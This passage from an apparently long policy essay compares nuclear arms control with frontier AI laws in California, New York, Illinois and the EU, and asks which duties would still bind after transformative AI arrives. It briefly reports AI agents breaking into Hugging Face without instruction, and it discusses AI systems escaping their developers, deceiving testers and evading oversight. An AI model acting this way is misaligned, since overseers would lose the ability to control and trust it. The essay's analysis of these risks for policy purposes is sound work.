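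The treaty therefore probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody can measure well by how much. Pressure from the superpowers on their allies also helped. The treaty came too late to keep China from getting the bomb. China's first test, in 1964, surprised both superpowers and helped bring about the treaty, which they began to work on together afterward.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

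Most of the limits on the largest arsenals are now gone. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they still kept to the limits, but neither could properly verify the other's compliance.

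The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than fifty years. Russia had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump ignored the offer because he wants a new treaty that includes China. Russia wants Britain and France included.

That month, according to the Kremlin, officials from both countries agreed that talks should start quickly. The talks had not begun by late September (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump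 said at the meeting, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them." China insists that the United States and Russia make substantial cuts first, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

The leaders also repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with helping to prepare the treaties of 1987 and 1991, so the new pledge may lead to treaties too. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the number of warheads available for use increased by about 130 during 2025. China has around 620 warheads and is adding them faster than any other country, and France has ordered an increase. SIPRI expects the long decline in the world total to reverse. In May, the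 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a document at their review conference for the third time in a row.

Rules adopted late can thus work for decades and then lapse. The same could happen to an AI treaty, or to a statute with an expiry date, if the governments that made it no longer wanted it.

### Uranium and model weights

Nuclear inspectors count physical material. A state needs kilograms of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for each bomb, and large facilities to produce it. Model weights are far easier to copy and hide. Inspectors could confirm that Iraq and Libya had given up their nuclear programmes, but there is not yet a way to confirm that a model has been deleted.

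Lessons about controlling materials therefore apply to training, where AI chips are the nearest counterpart to uranium, but not to the finished model. Even for training, they are partly discouraging, because Groves thought he controlled nearly all of the world's uranium and the Soviet Union still built a bomb in four years. A government that relies on a chip monopoly could be wrong in the same way if its rival finds another supply. More usefully, Iraq's hidden programme suggests that inspectors need the right to look for undeclared data centres as well as visit declared ones.

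The planners of 1946 also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in material that would make it useless for bombs, so that countries could safely have it. They acknowledged in their report that a skilled state could remove the added material, and the idea never worked as they hoped. AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. Lawmakers would repeat the planners' mistake if they let a dangerous model spread because it had such safeguards.

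### States and companies

Governments owned and paid for nuclear technology in the 1940s, whereas private companies develop most AI. This makes a late national law more promising than the Baruch Plan's failure suggests. Truman could not order Stalin to accept the plan, but the US Commerce Department could give orders to Anthropic in June 2026. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed about a year after the first bomb, is a better precedent for a statute such as New York's.

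Commercial interests also make AI harder to regulate than nuclear energy was in 1946. Hardly anyone earned money from nuclear energy then, so few people stood to lose income from strict control. Companies now sell AI worldwide, and a restriction would affect customers and investors at once. Commercial interests can sometimes support regulation, though. CSIS suggests that nuclear power station operators may press their governments to obey the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a violation could disrupt their business. AI companies might do the same if their access to chips or foreign customers depended on following shared rules.

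Inspections between rival governments would raise the same difficulty as in 1946. Chinese and American inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets in each other's data centres. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers had less incompatible interests and knew more about one another than the superpowers did in 1946. Their view is less reassuring now, because they wrote in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the end of New START.

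### Decades and months

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months. Epoch AI estimates that open AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so competitors may catch up roughly twelve times as fast. The IAEA opened 12 years after the first bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect after 25. At twelve times the speed, they would have taken about one year and two years. The comparison is crude, since matching a model's test scores is not the same as building a bomb, but it shows why governments cannot plan on having 25 years again.

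Slow work was only part of the reason nuclear diplomacy took so long. In July 1963, negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks, after years of earlier talks had made clear what each side could accept. Similar preparation would help with AI, but it has limits. The Kremlin expects a replacement for New START to need very long negotiations between experts, even though Moscow and Washington have been making such agreements since 1972.

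The nuclear arms race also reached a point where more weapons brought little advantage. Once a country could strike back after any attack, another thousand warheads hardly made it safer, so it could accept a limit without giving up much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point of this kind in AI. A country that stopped improving its models might fall further behind every month, which makes a late agreement on limits less likely than it was with missiles.

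### A weapon that cannot act by itself

Nuclear treaties could come late and still be useful because a warhead stays where people put it until somebody decides to use it. The treaties left thousands of weapons in existence, more than 2,000 of which are on high alert today, and governments relied on the fear of retaliation to keep anyone from launching them.

The same approach could work for a dangerous AI model that people still control. A state that used the model to attack a rival's power grid would have to expect a response, and a company that misused it could face prosecution. Rules adopted after the model exists, on who may hold it and how they may use it, would serve much the same purpose as the rules on warheads.

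Governments could not rely on deterrence against a system that acts without orders. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and nobody knows whether a threat of retaliation would influence an AI that had escaped its developer. Zaidi and Dafoe also expect accidents to be harder to manage with AI than with bombs or power plants, which do not adapt to what people do. Nuclear history therefore gives little reason to hope that governments could deal with an escaped system by making rules afterwards. To address that danger, rules on testing and containment have to apply before the developer runs the system.

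## Which legal measures would still bind and which would not

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write down how they look for dangerous abilities in their models and to follow what they wrote. New York and Illinois have adopted much the same approach. None of these three American state laws on frontier AI directly requires a developer to test a model before running it. Whether such duties would still bind after transformative AI arrives depends on four things, most of which can be found in the texts of the laws: what triggers the duties, whom they cover, whether they recur, and whether anyone can repair the damage after a breach.

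### What triggers each duty

All three acts are about "catastrophic risk". SB 53, as reproduced in the online AI law archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

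Some duties bind every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model above the state compute threshold. Others bind only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The attorneys general can seek the main fines only from large developers. A start-up that trained a transformative model before it had many customers would therefore have to publish a report when it released the model, but would face no fine under these acts if it didn't.

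| Measure | Trigger | Who must comply | How often | Can anyone repair a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model (states) | Release to outsiders | Frontier developers | Every release | The report, but not a release of weights |
| Safety framework (states) | Being a large developer | Large developers | Continuously | Usually |
| Summary of internal risks (states) | End of a reporting period | Large developers | Normally every three months | Partly |
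| Incident report (states) | A critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Every incident | Only if the danger is not over |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | An employee's warning | Frontier developers | Every warning | Mostly |
| Independent audit (Illinois) | The calendar | Large developers | Yearly | Yes |
| Restriction or recall (EU) | A Commission decision | Companies with models on the EU market | Whenever needed | Not for downloaded copies |
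| Liability | Injury or loss | Whoever a court holds responsible | Every injury | Only with money |
| Export controls | Transfer abroad | Exporters | Every transfer | Rarely |
| Wealth-sharing tax | Profit above a threshold | Profitable companies | Yearly | Yes, with back payments |

### Reports and safety frameworks

A developer may publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" the release, so officials might first read it when the public does. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, but only of those they carried out under their own frameworks. The states do not choose the tests or set a pass mark.

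New York nearly had a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). The governor signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act replaced the company's "safety and security protocol" with a framework modelled on California's. The amended text also drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and moves the start date from the ninetieth day after enactment to 1 January 2027, more than nine months later.

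European law is stricter on testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised methods, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their development as well as their sale and use. A state framework, by contrast, only has to describe the developer's approach.

The framework duty's great advantage is that it does not depend on a release. It applies for as long as the company is a large frontier developer, and the document must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The company can therefore break the law before any outsider has used the model. The framework also refers to the company's own thresholds and safeguards, so legislators need not rewrite the act whenever the models change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls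 mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But the developer can also loosen its own rules, provided it publishes a justification within 30 days.

Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. The later date for the framework probably matters little, because California already requires the same companies to have one.

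New York and Illinois do have one rule that applies before release. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither text lets officials refuse one because the model is dangerous, so the rule does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

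New York's act is more adaptable than the other two. It lets the responsible office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency (New York State Senate, 2026). California's statute gives no agency a comparable power. If a new danger appeared in 2027, New York might be able to demand information about it without waiting for the legislature, which is roughly what Winter and Bullock want from an option-preserving law.

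### Which incidents count

The states define "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if it does this outside a test designed to elicit such deception and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

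This leaves a gap where an early warning would help most. Suppose somebody steals the weights of a dangerous model in March and uses them in a fatal attack in September. Under the definition, the developer may have nothing to report until September, even though the harm became irreversible in March. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes. A legislature could easily close the gap by making theft and escape reportable whether or not they have hurt anyone.

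Whistleblower laws already protect some employees who warn of dangers such as a stolen copy of a model. In California and Illinois, a protected employee can warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain superiors about a specific and substantial danger to the public before any harm occurs. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, tell the employee each month what they have done about the warning, and normally report to directors every quarter. In California, a court can quickly order a company to stop retaliating, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a stolen copy by chance might have to rely on more general laws.

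### Outside checks

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit by a firm with no financial interest in the developer. The developer must give auditors access to everything they reasonably need, including material redacted from its public documents, but can require them to read that material on its premises. It must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the findings.

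Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But the auditor checks compliance only with the act's own requirements, which include no standard of safety, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The act also sets a deadline for publishing the first audit report but not for completing it, so the results may not appear until late 2028 or later.

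The European Commission can act without waiting for a yearly cycle. It can demand information from a company and evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do so, according to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission's *Article 93* lets it request safeguards. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes such a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue, in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The dialogue would suit a dispute about a slowly growing risk, but in an emergency the Commission would do better to skip it.

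All of this depends on the model being on the EU market, and the Act's exclusion of research models leaves some doubt about whether it covers models that never leave the company. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reduces that doubt by explaining that the exemption for some purely internal uses does not extend to models with systemic risk. A frontier model that runs a company's own operations is therefore probably covered, but the kind the sceptic is worried about, a model used only to design its successor, may not be.

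### Liability, exports and profits

The other three measures each start with a transaction or an injury rather than a filing. Liability law needs no AI statute, and the three state acts leave existing claims alone, but New York's and Illinois's do not let victims sue for breaches of the acts themselves. Liability law is long established, but new legislation could still weaken it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February of that year, would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer that had been merely careless could therefore avoid paying its victims if it had published those two documents.

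An export control applies each time somebody sends chips or access to a model abroad, so a late control can still block future transfers, though it seldom recovers what has already been sent. A tax on AI profits applies every year a company makes them, and the state can collect unpaid tax with interest. No country has yet passed a wealth-sharing tax as large as its advocates want, so the entries for that tax describe a proposal.

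### Three situations

Whether each duty would still bind depends on which of three situations transformative AI brings. In the first, very capable AI exists but firms take years to adopt it. In the second, AI does most AI research inside a few companies while governments still function. The third is loss of control in the strict sense, which is permanent by definition. Nobody could enforce anything after that, so the last column gives the most each measure could have contributed beforehand.

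| Measure | Slow spread | Automated research, working governments | Before an irreversible loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Binds | Binds only on release | Very little |
| Safety framework | Binds | Binds | Limits on internal use |
| Summary of internal risks | Binds | Binds, but may be late | A warning to officials |
| Incident report | Binds | Binds | A warning, if an earlier incident qualified |
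| Whistleblower protection | Binds | Binds, but protects fewer people | A warning before anyone is hurt |
| Independent audit | Binds | Binds, but often checks old models | Exposure of broken promises |
| EU restriction or recall | Binds | Binds for marketed models | Withdrawal of a weaker model |
| Liability | Binds | Binds, up to what the company can pay | A reason to take care |
| Export controls | Binds | Binds | Less pressure from foreign rivals |
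| Wealth-sharing tax | Binds, but may raise little | Binds, and may raise far more | Nothing |

If transformative AI spreads slowly, every legal duty that exists today will recur, because companies will go on releasing models, earning money and injuring people. But a law written for a handful of large developers may keep binding them while more and more of the risk comes from elsewhere. As training becomes cheaper, capable models from smaller companies will fall below the compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is already under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission also notes in its guidance that someone who adapts another company's model does not automatically take on all the duties of its maker.

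In the second situation, what triggers each duty matters most. A company can use an unreleased model for a year without publishing a report on it, but it has to follow its framework throughout. It also has to keep sending quarterly summaries, though California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the state office to agree to it. This small difference could become important if a model can help build its successor in three months, because an official would then want summaries more often than the company might choose to send them.

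Whistleblower protection weakens as AI replaces the staff who could speak up. If a company replaced 90 of its 100 risk assessors with AI systems, the statute would protect only the remaining 10. The audit becomes less useful when models change quickly, because an auditor who spends three months examining last year's compliance might report on models the company no longer uses. The findings would still show whether the company keeps its promises.

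Whether the state acts would bind also depends on who runs the research. The New York and Illinois acts place duties only on nongovernmental persons, so neither would bind the federal government if it took over a laboratory. California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If the federal government decided that automated AI research was a matter of national security, it could therefore displace part of California's act by contract, without a vote in Congress. The entries marked "binds" assume that the research stays under private control and that no federal contract or statute overrides the measure.

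Liability binds in the second situation, but only up to what the defendant can pay. Property damage must reach $1 billion to count as a catastrophe under the statute, and the worst cases could cost many times more than any company or its insurers own. Fines are smaller still, with California's maximum of $1 million per violation equal to a thousandth of that threshold. The threat of paying can change a developer's conduct only in advance, when the developer decides how much risk to take.

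The last column does not apply if people could still contain the loss of control. Most of these measures would bind again once they did.

### Whether a binding duty reduces the danger

A company can fully obey a law and remain just as dangerous. Someone whose main fear is human extinction would therefore ask how each measure could make extinction less likely, and would rank the measures differently from the table.

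Safety frameworks rank near the top of the table because they bind continuously, but requiring them would reduce the risk of extinction only a little. Most leading companies already had them, and a company that must follow its framework has a reason to promise little in it. Mandatory tests have a small chance of catching a disaster before it happens. A system that could kill everyone could presumably also deceive its testers, so the tests are more useful for what they reveal about weaker models. Strong security for model weights would score very well on preventing extinction because it would make theft harder and reduce the pressure to race, but effective security may be too demanding to count as light regulation. Export controls slow foreign rivals, but American laboratories feel the most competition from one another. A wealth-sharing tax does best of all in the second situation but has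 almost no way of preventing extinction.

Incident reports and whistleblower protection could both lead indirectly to a much stronger law, by making it more likely that the public learns about frightening AI behaviour and demands one. But there may be no suitable incident, or it may come too late. Weak laws might also get in the way of stronger ones by letting legislators say they have already dealt with the problem. Psychologists have tested the related idea that people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one, but the results are mixed and may not apply to legislatures.

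The two tests are compatible but address different parts of the sceptic's case. The table shows that late laws would not be worthless, since many of their duties would still serve a purpose, but it does not show that they are strong enough to deal with the worst danger. For someone who thinks extinction is likely, the main value of the present laws may be the staff, records and reporting channels they put in place. These take time to set up, and a stricter law would need them as soon as legislators changed their minds.

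### A formula for the value of a late law

A simple formula brings the arguments about timing together. Let *a* be the share of a law's value that it achieves before anyone can enforce it. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives before enforcement, and *b* the value that the rest of the law keeps in that case, where 1 means all of it. As a fraction of its full value, the law is then worth

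*a* + (1 − *a*)[(1 − *p*) + *pb*].

The first term is the value that early compliance has already secured. The square bracket averages over whether enforcement or transformative AI comes first. With probability 1 − *p* the law is enforceable in time and the remaining value counts in full, and with probability *p* transformative AI arrives first and only a fraction *b* of that value counts.

Suppose a law has already achieved 20% of its value (*a* = 0.2), transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving before the law is enforced (*p* = 0.6), and the law would still deliver 30% of its remaining value if that happened (*b* = 0.3). The law can then be expected to deliver 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.58 of its remaining value. Multiplying that by the remaining 0.8 gives about 0.46, and adding the 0.2 already achieved gives 0.66. On average, the law keeps about two-thirds of its value, even though transformative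 AI will probably arrive before enforcement. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI law.

The next table starts from the sceptic's values and changes one input at a time, which shows what each of the other views disputes.

| View | *a* | *p* | *b* | Value of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late laws are worthless | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Transformative AI is further off | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 |
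| Companies comply early | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Law matters most during diffusion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Wealth-sharing gains value | 0 | 0.6 | 5 | 3.40 |

A value of 3.4 means that a wealth-sharing law would be worth more than three times what it would be if transformative AI were certain to come after enforcement. This result requires *b* to be above 1, which the sceptic's premise about value after arrival rules out. People who expect irreversible events would set *b* closer to zero, as would those who doubt that governments could still enforce anything. The doubt about governments applies to every row, including the last. If no state could collect the tax, the value of the wealth-sharing law would fall from 3.4 to 0.4.

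Early arrival could take several forms, and *b* is an average over them. If an early arrival brought a one-in-four chance of irreversible loss of control, which would leave a law with no value, and the law otherwise kept 40% of its value, *b* would be 0.75 × 0.4, or 0.3. The same one-in-four chance would lower the wealth-sharing law's *b* from 5 to 3.75 and the law's value from 3.4 to 2.65.

In the two-thirds example, the three inputs have similar effects. Raising *a* by 0.1 adds about 0.04 to the result, raising *b* by 0.1 adds about 0.05, and lowering *p* by 0.1 adds about 0.06. Giving companies a reason to prepare, or making the duties recur after release, could therefore do about as much good for a late law as arguing over forecasts. Legislators can also lower *p* directly by bringing the enforcement date forward.

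The formula overstates the value of a law that becomes enforceable a week before transformative AI arrives. It counts that law at full value, although a regulator can do very little in a week. New York's law would be nearly in that position if a superhuman AI researcher appeared in February 2027. The formula also assumes that companies comply early no matter when AI arrives. If they make most of their changes in the last weeks before a deadline, as the websites did before Europe's data protection rules, AI arriving a year before the deadline would eliminate much of *a* as well.

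Harm is harder to include in the formula. A negative *b* can represent a law that does damage after arrival, such as an emergency power that a ruler turns against opponents. With *a* = 0.2, *p* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.5, the result drops to 0.28. But a badly designed law may do harm whenever it applies, by delaying useful medicines or protecting large companies from small ones. Its full value is then low or negative, and keeping two-thirds of that value would not make it a good law. The formula also leaves out the value of a weak law that makes a stronger one possible.

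The formula also doesn't show whether to work on the law, because that depends on what the same people could do instead. Suppose that a law would be worth 100 units if it came in time, and that the sceptic values it at 40 while someone who accepts the more favourable inputs values it at 66. Their dispute about late laws changes the decision only when the value of the alternative falls between those two estimates. If the same effort spent on technical safety research would produce 50 units, the sceptic should choose the research and the other person should choose the law. If the research would produce 80 units, both should choose the research, and if it would produce 30, both should choose the law.
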